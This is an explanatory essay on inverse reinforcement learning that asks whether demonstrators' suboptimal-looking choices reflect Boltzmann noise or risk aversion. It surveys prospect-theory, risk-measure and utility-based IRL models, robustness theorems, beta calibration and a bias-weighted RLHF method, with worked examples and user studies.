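# Boltzmann noise and risk aversion as explanations of suboptimal-looking demonstrations

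## Inferring rewards from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores each step an agent takes, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. The person or agent whose choices are recorded is the demonstrator. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives some typical cases: an economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. The problem is "inverse" because the record in each case contains situations and actions but no rewards.

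In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, which is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Suppose one driver in such a data set passes up the shortest road. She may have missed a turn, she may like the view on the other road, or she may dislike the risk that the short road, which is quick on most days, will be jammed. The trip log is the same in all three cases, but a system that plans her next trip should treat them differently.

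### Why IRL needs a likelihood

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the demonstrator can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after an action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the demonstrator got there.

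The return is the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, usually with later rewards discounted: r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ and so on, with δ between 0 and 1. Because chance affects what happens next, one action can lead to different returns. Its expected return is the average of these, weighted by probability. Q(a) is the standard symbol for the expected return of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. In a single choice between sums of money, no further actions follow, so Q(a) is just the expected reward.

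Early work assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addressed the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. In most decision processes, one action is strictly best in each state, so an optimal demonstrator always takes it. But as Rawat and Rust point out, people in the same state choose differently, and a deterministic rule cannot explain this variation. If the data contain both action A and action B in the same state, any reward that makes one strictly better than the other gives the data zero probability, so only rewards that make A and B exactly equally good remain possible.

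The remedy is a likelihood, which gives the probability of each choice under each candidate reward, so that an unexpected choice counts against a candidate without eliminating it. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use the Bayesian version, in which a prior distribution over reward functions is multiplied by the likelihood of the demonstrations and rescaled to give a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each reward remains. Usually many remain plausible. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can induce the same optimal behaviour. (A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.) The inferred reward therefore depends heavily on the likelihood, which contains all the researcher's assumptions about how the demonstrator's preferences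 lead to actions. If those assumptions are false, they introduce errors into the inferred reward.

### The Boltzmann model

The default likelihood is the Boltzmann model, also called softmax, logit choice or noisy rationality:

P(a) = exp(beta · Q(a)) / Σ exp(beta · Q(b)), where the sum runs over all available options b.

Beta, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At beta = 0 every term equals 1, so the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random. As beta grows, the probability of choosing the best option rises towards 1. With two options, this probability depends only on beta times the difference in expected reward. The demonstrator picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time when that product is 1, about 88 per cent when it is 2, and more than 99 per cent when it is 5.

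Beta therefore means little on its own. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its value depends on the unit of utility. Someone who switches from measuring utility in dollars to measuring it in cents must divide beta by 100 to keep the predicted choices the same. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), much applied work uses a single fixed beta to represent the overall noisiness of human feedback.

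One derivation of the Boltzmann formula starts from the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the relative odds of choosing A over B should not depend on which other options are available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) adopts a slightly stronger form, in which those odds depend only on the difference in value between A and B. With three options, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. The function that turns value differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and only an exponential does this while making better options more probable. Pitis proposes the axioms as a standard for designing agents, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

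A second derivation of the Boltzmann model comes from economics. The demonstrator adds a private random shock to the value of each option and picks the highest total without error. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look to an observer exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts. The "noise" here is the observer's ignorance of the demonstrator's passing tastes. Kang proves that records of behaviour cannot distinguish this model from the machine-learning version, in which the agent gets a bonus for randomising. So even before risk aversion is considered, "noise" can mean both real mistakes and reasons the observer cannot see.

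Pitis also distinguishes randomness in the world, such as whether a road jams, from randomness in the demonstrator's choices, such as taking one road today and another tomorrow. Beta describes only the randomness in choices. The standard model averages over chance outcomes before it models the choice, and Bajgar and colleagues note that their demonstrations therefore carry information only about the expectation of the reward. Such a demonstrator is risk-neutral, ranking options by expected reward alone.

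In the Boltzmann model, errors are also independent of one another. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, and the observer knows the reward and cannot revise it. The person takes route A for four days. On the fifth morning the model still predicts route B with the same confidence as on the first, because if errors are independent, four deviations carry no information about a fifth. People are more consistent than this, because whatever leads someone to take route A, whether habit, limited attention or a settled bias, tends to persist from one day to the next.

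### Risk aversion

Such consistency may come from risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher expected value. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) illustrates it with a choice between $100 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $130, with nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × $130 = $104, which is $4 more than the sure amount, but according to the paper people tend to take the $100. Suppose a hypothetical demonstrator faces this choice 100 times and takes the sure amount 75 times.

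Economists have two main ways of representing a preference like this. The older is utility curvature. It leaves the probabilities alone and lets the value of money grow ever more slowly, so that the hundredth dollar adds less than the tenth. The person maximises expected utility: the utility of each outcome, weighted by its probability. In their survey of the field, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, give the two commonest forms, where y is the person's final wealth:

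- Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA): u(y) = −exp(−r·y)/r, or simply u(y) = y when r = 0.
- Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA): u(y) = y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or u(y) = ln y when ρ = 1.

A higher r or ρ means more risk aversion. Under CARA, a person's existing wealth does not affect their choices between gambles. This is convenient because researchers often cannot observe wealth, but it is hard to believe because people presumably mind a given gamble less as they get richer. CRRA captures this effect, but using it requires knowing the person's wealth.

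The missing number, the person's existing wealth, can determine which option they prefer. With ρ = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of wealth. For someone with no other money, the sure $100 is worth √100 = 10 and the 80% chance of $130 is worth 0.8 × √130, or about 9.1, so they prefer the sure amount. If the same person has $10,000 in the bank, the sure amount is worth 100.50 and the gamble 100.52. They now prefer the gamble because the utility curve is almost straight over a range of $130 at that level of wealth.

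A utility function curved enough to explain caution over small sums tends to imply absurd caution over large ones. Barseghyan and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Rabin's calculation that a person who would reject an even chance of losing $10 or winning $10.10 at every level of wealth must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. This is a serious problem for explaining risk aversion by curvature alone, though some economists reply that a single utility function need not govern all of a person's decisions.

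Probability weighting locates the attitude in the odds. The person multiplies each outcome by a decision weight that may differ from its true probability. In the pattern most studies report, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A widely used formula, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 leaves probabilities as they are. From their experiments Tversky and Kahneman suggested γ = 0.61 for gains. At that value an 80 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.61, and the gamble is worth about $79 even to someone for whom every dollar counts the same. The sure $100 wins comfortably.

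The two representations predict the same choice here but differ in other cases. Under the same weighting function, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.13, so a 5 per cent chance of $130, with an expected value of $6.50, is worth roughly $17. The person who chose the safe option over an 80 per cent chance would therefore also buy lottery tickets. A person with concave utility and undistorted probabilities never pays more for a gamble than its expected value. Both accounts capture the basic intuition of risk aversion, which O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018) stress is not tied to expected utility.

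Unlike noise, curvature and weighting are systematic. They shift a demonstrator's choices in the same direction each time the same gamble comes up, so their effect does not average out over a longer record. *Limited or Biased* (2022), on human investors, similarly divides departures from optimal choice into random errors and consistent bias.

Adjusting beta can compensate for some biases but not others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a test on simulated demonstrators with biases unknown to the learner. Fitting beta improved the inferred rewards when the demonstrators were short-sighted, but not when they were optimistic. Optimism is closer to a risk attitude than short-sightedness is, because it also concerns how people treat uncertain outcomes. Noise and risk attitude can occur together. Kwon and colleagues transform both the rewards and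 the probabilities, then put the result into the Boltzmann formula, keeping its coefficient.

### Four readings of 75 choices

The demonstrator may have wanted only to make as much money as possible on average, in which case the 75 safe choices were errors. But if the reward is the money itself, no setting of the coefficient makes an inferior option the most likely choice, as Stanford AI Lab explains in its account of the work by Kwon and colleagues. At most, the model can make the two options equally likely. Calling the 75 choices noise therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the demonstrator cares about more than the dollars, or that the choices were not independent and one early mistake became a habit, as with route A.

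If the demonstrator's utility is concave, her safe choices reflect what she wanted and the 25 gambles were mistakes. Probability weighting leads to the same reading of this record, but in this case her utility is linear in money and she treats an 80 per cent chance as if it were much smaller.

The remaining possibility is that the risk aversion a researcher measures in this demonstrator is partly an effect of error. Judging the gamble requires working out, at least roughly, 80 per cent of $130, whereas the sure $100 requires no arithmetic. Someone who judges gambles imprecisely may choose the sure $100 more often than not without any dislike of risk. A utility curve fitted to her choices would then describe them correctly but overstate her dislike of risk.

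Both explanations predict that the demonstrator will take the safe option about 75 per cent of the time if offered the same choice again, so the difference between them matters mainly when a learner has to choose on her behalf. If she wanted to maximise her expected winnings and chose the safe option by mistake, a learner that copies her caution costs her $4 per choice on average, or $400 over 100 choices. If she is risk-averse because her utility is curved, a learner that always gambles for her exposes her each time to a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, a risk she declined three times out of four.

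Utility curvature and probability weighting also predict different choices when the options change. Barseghyan and colleagues consider households that face a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000. They construct two models that match the same demand for full insurance exactly, one with undistorted probabilities and one in which households treat the 5 per cent chance as 10 per cent. For a policy with a $2,500 deductible, the model with undistorted probabilities predicts higher demand.

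The learner must also decide whether to use the demonstrator's odds or its own. If her distorted weights turn out to be misperceptions, a learner that uses them protects her against dangers she overestimates, while one that ignores them overrides what she chose. Barseghyan and colleagues treat this as an open dispute about welfare, which a better model of behaviour can frame but not resolve. Another thousand rounds of the same choice would give a more precise estimate of the proportion, around 75 per cent, but would still not show which explanation is right without some assumption about how the demonstrator turns wants into choices.

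## The case for treating deviations as noise

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that the demonstrator wants the option with the higher expected reward and sometimes takes another one by accident, though few believe this literally. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains. The case for the Boltzmann model is that researchers can use it to infer a lot from a record of choices, and that some of its conclusions hold even when its assumptions are false.

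### Where the formula came from

Luce proposed his choice rule in 1959 to describe how people choose. Ramachandran and Amir brought the formula into IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), as the likelihood in the Bayesian method. According to *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they made the probability of an action proportional to exp(α·Q), where α is the same parameter as beta.

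A year later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starting from noisy records of real driving. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the averages in such records, such as the distance on interstates or the number of hard left turns. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out of these distributions, which adds the fewest assumptions to the data. In that distribution, the probability of a route rises exponentially with its total reward. (When outcomes are uncertain, scoring whole courses of action this way implicitly treats the demonstrator as optimistic.) According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, routes predicted by maximum entropy matched the drivers' real routes by 78.8 per cent on average, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model in the style of Ramachandran and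 Amir. A method that looks for a reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by a margin, with no model of noise, reached 75.3 per cent.

Pitis lists several further derivations, including one from the economics of attention that gives a reason to expect noise from sensible people. If learning about the options takes effort, measured by Shannon's mutual information, an agent who weighs that effort against the benefit of choosing well will choose by a logit rule. Such an agent makes some errors because avoiding them would take more effort than the decision deserves.

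### What users of the model gain

The likelihood of a record is the product of one factor per choice, so a researcher who can compute Q-values for a candidate reward can score it against any data. The demonstrations can be incomplete or have gaps, and they need not be optimal, which *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists among the advantages of the Bayesian approach. The same formula covers other kinds of feedback, because someone who compares two robot trajectories or presses an emergency stop is also choosing from a set of options. Beta is still the only parameter to set.

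Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator's errors also carry information about her rewards. Suppose she chooses repeatedly among options A, B and C. If she always takes A, we can infer that A is best but not how B compares with C. If she takes A 70 times, B 20 times and C 10 times, we can estimate the differences in reward from the odds. A's reward is higher than B's by ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25, and B's is higher than C's by ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69, in units of 1/beta.

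Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With unlimited data, a true Boltzmann demonstrator's choices determine how her reward ranks all possible policies in the environment, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal demonstrator's choices generally determine only which policies are best.

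*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the contrast also appears when demonstrators are still finding out what they like. Suppose an observer knows only that the demonstrator's average regret, the reward she loses by not always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn to predict the best action, but no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards. If instead she follows the Boltzmann model while her estimates of the rewards improve, the observer can recover the rewards from how often she takes each action, given beta and a fixed total for the rewards.

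This extra information is reliable only if the formula that converts odds into rewards is right. Pitis notes that with two options, Luce's axiom does not single out the exponential, because any increasing function of the difference in value would satisfy it. With many similar options, the axiom becomes implausible. Pitis imagines eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent. A person who first chose between the two ideas and then picked a wording would take the eleventh answer half the time. An IRL method that assumes this formula would wrongly infer that she liked that answer much better than the others.

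### How wrong the model can be

A demonstrator's planner is the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour. An IRL model is misspecified if it assumes the wrong planner. Suppose the learner assumes planner f, while the demonstrator has the true reward R and uses planner g. With unlimited data, the learner infers some reward R′ that would produce the same behaviour under f, so f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if, for every R, every R′ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R. They also require that the learner infers a reward equivalent to R when the demonstrator does use f, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

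They use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, R′ and R must make the same policies optimal. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to exactly those planners that meet two conditions for every reward function:

- Every action has a probability above zero in every state.
- In every state, the most probable actions are exactly the ones with the highest expected return.

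The second condition matters more than the first. The Boltzmann model always infers that the demonstrator's most frequent action is the best one, so it is right whenever the demonstrator does choose the best action most often. The first condition matters less because most sensible algorithms will treat an action that never occurs as merely improbable.

This class of planners is large. The errors need not follow an exponential formula, beta need not be constant, and the demonstrator may even favour one bad option over another, as long as she takes the best option most often. The assumption that she always acts optimally, however, is not robust to any misspecification. This result is the best formal argument for using the Boltzmann model on people who do not fit it.

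By the stronger standard, the guarantee holds if the value of beta is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. So the detailed information in the example of A, B and C, including whether B is better than C, is reliable only if the demonstrator actually follows the formula.

Even the weaker guarantee fails if the learner has the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate show that an arbitrarily small mistake in either can, in the worst case, leave the inferred reward far from the true one. They also prove that two nearly identical policies can come from very different rewards, but their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they expect to be rare in practice.

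A demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model also falls outside the class. She values having several actions available later, so she may often choose an action with a lower expected return because it leads to a state with more options.

### Does a cautious demonstrator qualify?

Skalse and Abate leave models of risk aversion to future work, but their conditions are easy to apply to the demonstrator who took a sure $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $130 in 75 of 100 trials. If her reward is the money, the gamble has the higher expected reward, but she usually declines it. This violates the second condition, so the guarantee does not apply to her. A learner that can adjust the reward instead of using the dollar amounts will infer that the safe option is better.

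Even so, risk aversion spoils only some inferences. Suppose she values money by its square root and has no other wealth. She then prefers an 80 per cent chance of a larger prize to the sure $100 only if the prize exceeds $156.25, whereas a risk-neutral person would take the gamble for any prize above $125. Outside the range from $125 to $156.25, her usual choice also has the higher expected reward, so the Boltzmann model identifies the better option. Inside that range it identifies the wrong one, and more data only strengthens the error. Treating caution as noise therefore causes few errors in a data set where few of the choices are this close.

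The verdict also depends on what counts as her reward. If her reward is the square root of the money, her usual choice is the better one and she satisfies the second condition. But if she instead weights probabilities, treating an 80 per cent chance as if it were about 61 per cent, she makes the same choices here as a demonstrator who is mistaken about the transition probabilities, and the Boltzmann model is not robust to such mistakes.

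### Fitting beta

An obvious remedy for a wrong beta is to estimate it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate beta for each person by maximum likelihood. But beta can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, and choices alone do not determine that scale.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues solve this with a calibration phase in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They tell the person what reward to pursue, collect feedback, and find the beta that best explains it. With the reward known, only beta is left to estimate. In simulated grid worlds, they used four calibration rewards with five pieces of feedback for each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated person made many errors, the fitted beta led to much better decisions than the common default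 of 1, and did about as well as the true value.

They also found that setting beta too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the person makes a single mistake and picks an option whose true reward is 2 units lower than that of the only alternative. Under the true reward function, this choice has a probability of about 12 per cent if beta is 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if beta is 5. With the higher beta, one mistake leads the learner to nearly rule out the true reward function. Bajgar and colleagues tested four values of beta against demonstrators who ranged from random to optimal, and also found it safer to underestimate slightly. These findings are consistent with the theorem that a wrong beta is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data, while real learners often have only a handful of choices.

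A small user study supports the method. Seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using a deliberately slippery control for the demonstrations. Fitting beta improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations. It made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost optimally.

As with optimism, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting beta did not help with pessimism, the simulated bias closest to risk aversion. Their simulated person multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value) and rescales, so a negative τ inflates the chances of bad outcomes. Performance worsened as τ moved away from zero. At the extreme settings, τ = 40 and τ = −40, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour about equally badly under every candidate reward function, so the learner could not pick out the true one. The best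 value of beta also changed from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on one task could mislead the learner on the next.

### Lowering beta for suspect choices

A more recent proposal gives each choice its own beta. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to earn high predicted rewards. Horter and colleagues ask a second language model to judge how likely it is that a given preference reflects a cognitive bias. They turn its score D, between 0 and 1, into a value of beta:

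beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the score at which beta falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A preference with a score of 0.2 then gets a beta of 0.998, while one with a score of 0.6 gets 0.002 and so has almost no effect on the reward model.

The experiments used simulated preferences. Each question had a correct answer and an answer that showed a known bias, and the training data favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On a set of about 29,000 questions, the language model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time before training. Training with adjusted betas raised this to 67.6 per cent, while training with random betas or one fixed beta (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) lowered it to about 1.7 per cent. On a smaller set of 205 questions, adjusted betas reached 49.2 per cent, against 9 to 10 per cent for the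 alternatives, but with only 21 test questions the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The formula shows why no fixed beta leads the learner to conclude that the gamble is better. Let Δ be the reward of the safe option minus that of the gamble. For the record of 75 safe choices and 25 gambles, the best fit satisfies beta × Δ = ln 3, or about 1.10. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.5 doubles Δ from 1.10 to 2.20, so the learner infers a stronger preference for the safe option. A prior on Δ centred on zero would pull the estimate towards indifference but not past it, and at beta = 0 the learner would ignore the record.

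To reverse the conclusion, the learner must give the two kinds of choice different betas. In this record, the gamble looks better only if each gamble counts more than three times as much as each safe choice. The method of Horter and colleagues can assign different betas because its score depends on which answer the person chose. When they scored only the question, so that both answers got the same beta, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4 per cent, no better than without any adjustment. Selective weighting also needs some unbiased choices to amplify. If the demonstrator had taken the safe option all 100 times, no positive betas could have made the gamble look better.

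The method therefore depends on a judge that can already detect which way the bias runs. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with over 85 per cent accuracy, the correct-answer rate was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed beta. For the four types with accuracy below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point. For some types the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and the researchers reversed them using 20 labelled examples of each type. They could do this because every question had a correct answer.

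Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but defend it where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. A choice between $100 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $130 has no correct answer. A judge that classed caution as a bias could treat the demonstrator's 100 choices as evidence that she prefers the gamble, while one that classed it as a preference would still rank the safe option higher.

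## The case for treating deviations as risk attitude

A learner can also account for caution, without calling it an error or changing the reward, by making risk attitude part of the planner and estimating it from the demonstrator's choices alongside the noise. The main argument for this is that the Boltzmann model, whatever its beta, never predicts that people will choose the worse option more than half the time. When they choose it well over half the time, and a theory of risk predicts that preference, noise alone does not explain their choices.

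Researchers have proposed several models of this type. The models differ in whether risk attitude affects the value of each outcome, the probabilities, the way the demonstrator learns, or the value of her total earnings.

### Prospect theory inside the Boltzmann formula

Kwon and colleagues use cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. They replace the expected reward in the Boltzmann formula with a subjective value. To compute it, they start by transforming each outcome R:

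v(R) = R^a if R ≥ 0, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^b if R < 0.

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. When they are below 1, each additional dollar of gain or loss counts for less than the last. When λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

The model then ranks gains from best to worst and applies the weighting function w, which exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, to their cumulative probabilities. The best outcome gets the weight w(p₁), the next gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. Suppose a lottery pays $100 with probability 0.1, $50 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.61, the $100 prize gets a weight of about 0.19, the $50 prize 0.23 and the zero outcome 0.58, so the extreme outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and the middle one gets less. The model weights losses the same way, starting from the worst outcome and using a separate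 parameter δ, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Whether weighting by rank is a mistake or a rational response to risk is a separate dispute.

The subjective value of an action is the weighted sum of its transformed outcomes. With γ = 0.61 and a = 1, the 80 per cent chance of $130 is again worth about $79. A beta of 0.052 per dollar then gives about 75 safe choices in 100.

Kwon and colleagues assume that the learner is given the rewards and the true probabilities. It uses the choices to estimate only beta and the five numbers that describe the attitude to risk.

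### Worst-case expectations

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues wanted a model that also covers unknown probabilities. Their motivating example is the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. When drawing red wins $10, people prefer the urn with the known mix. They still prefer it when black wins instead, although no single belief about the unknown urn justifies both preferences. They seem to dislike not knowing the odds, and no utility function over the two outcomes can represent that.

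The model works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A coherent risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number and satisfies four axioms:

- If one cost is never higher than another, whatever happens, its risk is not higher either.
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the risk.
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive factor multiplies the risk by the same factor.
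- The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

Ordinary expected value meets all four. So does conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For the gamble on $130, the worst half of the cases consists of the 20 per cent that pay nothing and another 30 per cent that pay $130. Their average is 0.3 × 130 / 0.5 = $78, so someone who judges gambles by their worst half takes the sure $100.

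A theorem from mathematical finance establishes that every coherent risk measure equals the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. In the example, the envelope contains every chance of winning from 60 to 100 per cent, and the worst of these again gives 0.6 × $130 = $78. The demonstrator is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true probabilities, and she cares only about the worst outcome if it contains every possible distribution.

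The learner can therefore infer a risk attitude without choosing a formula for it in advance. If it knows the reward and sees the demonstrator take the gamble, it can infer that every distribution in her envelope makes the gamble worth at least $100. It can then rule out every distribution that puts the chance of winning below 100/130, or about 77 per cent. Each new choice can rule out more distributions. In a simulation with error-free demonstrators and three possible disturbances, the learner predicted new actions well after about ten demonstrations.

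Singh and colleagues also handle an unknown cost by writing it as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and speed, and inferring the weights and the envelope together. For longer sequences of decisions, they apply the risk measure stage by stage and put the resulting values into the Boltzmann formula.

Researchers can test the second axiom by giving the demonstrator $10,000 before she chooses. The money adds the same amount to every outcome, so the axiom implies that her preference won't change, whereas under square-root utility she switched to the gamble.

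### Surprises and total returns

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) models risk attitude as part of how the demonstrator learns. The model builds on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q for each action and adjusts it after every trial in proportion to the surprise. The surprise is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus Q. Before updating Q, the agent in this model applies a value function like v above to the surprise, which can make disappointments count for more than pleasant surprises.

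Suppose disappointments count double and the agent tries the gamble on $130 many times. Her estimate settles where the weighted surprises cancel out:

0.8 × (130 − Q) = 2 × 0.2 × Q, so Q ≈ $87.

She therefore prefers the sure $100 even though she has experienced the true frequencies. Even a ratio of 1.2 to 1 would make her indifferent. The learner knows the rewards and adjusts the parameters of the value function until the Boltzmann formula, applied to these estimates, reproduces the observed choices. Ratliff and Mazumdar tested this only on simulated agents, though one test combined simulated passengers with real prices and travel times for ride-sharing trips in Washington.

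Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, apply a utility function U to the whole return instead. Their demonstrator chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where H is the number of steps. A concave U makes her risk-averse and a convex one makes her risk-seeking. If U is a straight line, or if nothing in the environment is left to chance, she behaves as a risk-neutral demonstrator would.

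Under this model, the right action can depend on what the demonstrator has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli consider a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to be more willing to gamble with €1,000 already in their wallet than with nothing. In ordinary decision processes, an optimal policy needs only the current state, so a planner for this model has to add the winnings so far to the state. The learner knows the reward and infers U. They call learning both at once the more interesting and more challenging problem, and leave it open.

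*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026), first released in October 2025, reverses what is known and what is learned. It treats the reward for each action as a random quantity and infers its whole distribution. Methods that match only expected returns cannot distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean, even if one has far more extreme values. Wu and colleagues instead look for rewards under which the expert's return exceeds every threshold at least as often as the learner's does. Anyone who prefers more to less would then favour the expert's returns, whatever their attitude to risk.

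However, they fix a risk measure before learning starts instead of inferring the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The default measure is the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns. By that measure, an 80 per cent chance of $130 is worth nothing, because the worst 5 per cent of cases all pay nothing. The method's success at recovering rewards is therefore not evidence that real demonstrators are this cautious.

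| Model | Where risk attitude enters | Reward | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Value and probability of each outcome | Known | Learned |
| Singh and colleagues | Set of probabilities, judged by the worst | Known or learned | Learned |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Response to surprises while learning | Known | Learned |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Utility of the total return | Known | Learned |
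| Wu and colleagues | Extra weight on the lowest returns | Learned, as a distribution | Fixed in advance |

Only Singh and colleagues infer both what the demonstrator wants and how she treats risk from the same demonstrations. The models with a known reward identify only the risk attitude that best explains her choices, on the assumption that she wants exactly what the researcher thinks she wants.

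### A traffic light and a tower of cups

Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people online and asked them to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turns yellow. Running a red light would cost them a $500 ticket, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The light would turn red with a probability of either 95 or 5 per cent. Some questions stated this probability, some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and some gave no figure. People had eight seconds to answer in one round and no time limit in the other.

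Most people stopped in every condition. At 95 per cent, stopping also had the higher expected reward, and the two models predicted the answers about equally well. At 5 per cent, accelerating had the higher expected reward, so the Boltzmann model could not predict that most people would stop. Kwon and colleagues scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed shares of each action, so a lower score means a closer fit. Over all conditions, the prospect-theory model scored −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3, and the difference came from the 5 per cent condition.

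Carelessness is a poor explanation for this result. When the expected rewards were far apart, the participants took the better action in 93 per cent of trials. Carelessness should cause more errors as the options get closer in value, but only up to half of all choices. A better rival explanation is that the participants cared about more than the ticket and the late fine. Someone who dislikes running red lights, or who pictures a crash, has a reason to stop that isn't included in the stated rewards.

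The other main experiment avoids this problem because its rewards were points in a game. People used a robot arm to stack cups into one of two towers. The stable tower took more effort, never fell and earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so its expected value was 21 points. Of 50 people who answered online, a large majority chose the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the Boltzmann model −1.3. With natural logarithms, a 50:50 forecast would also score −1.3 if about 85 per cent of people chose the stable tower, so the Boltzmann model seems to have predicted their choices no better than chance.

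A difference of one point leaves little room for misjudgement, though. The unstable tower is the better choice only if its chance of standing is above 20/105, or about 19 per cent. The online participants had to estimate that chance from five videos, one of which showed the tower standing. Anyone who estimated 18 per cent instead of 20 would expect more points from the stable tower, and so would have reason to build it even without being risk-averse.

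In the laboratory, ten people each built ten practice towers and then two more, one with a Boltzmann robot and one with a prospect-theory robot. They could learn the odds from experience, but a person who tried the unstable tower five times had a one-in-three chance of seeing it fall every time. People built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, and it kept reaching for the cups they wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the work as more efficient, although their preference for this robot fell just short of statistical significance.

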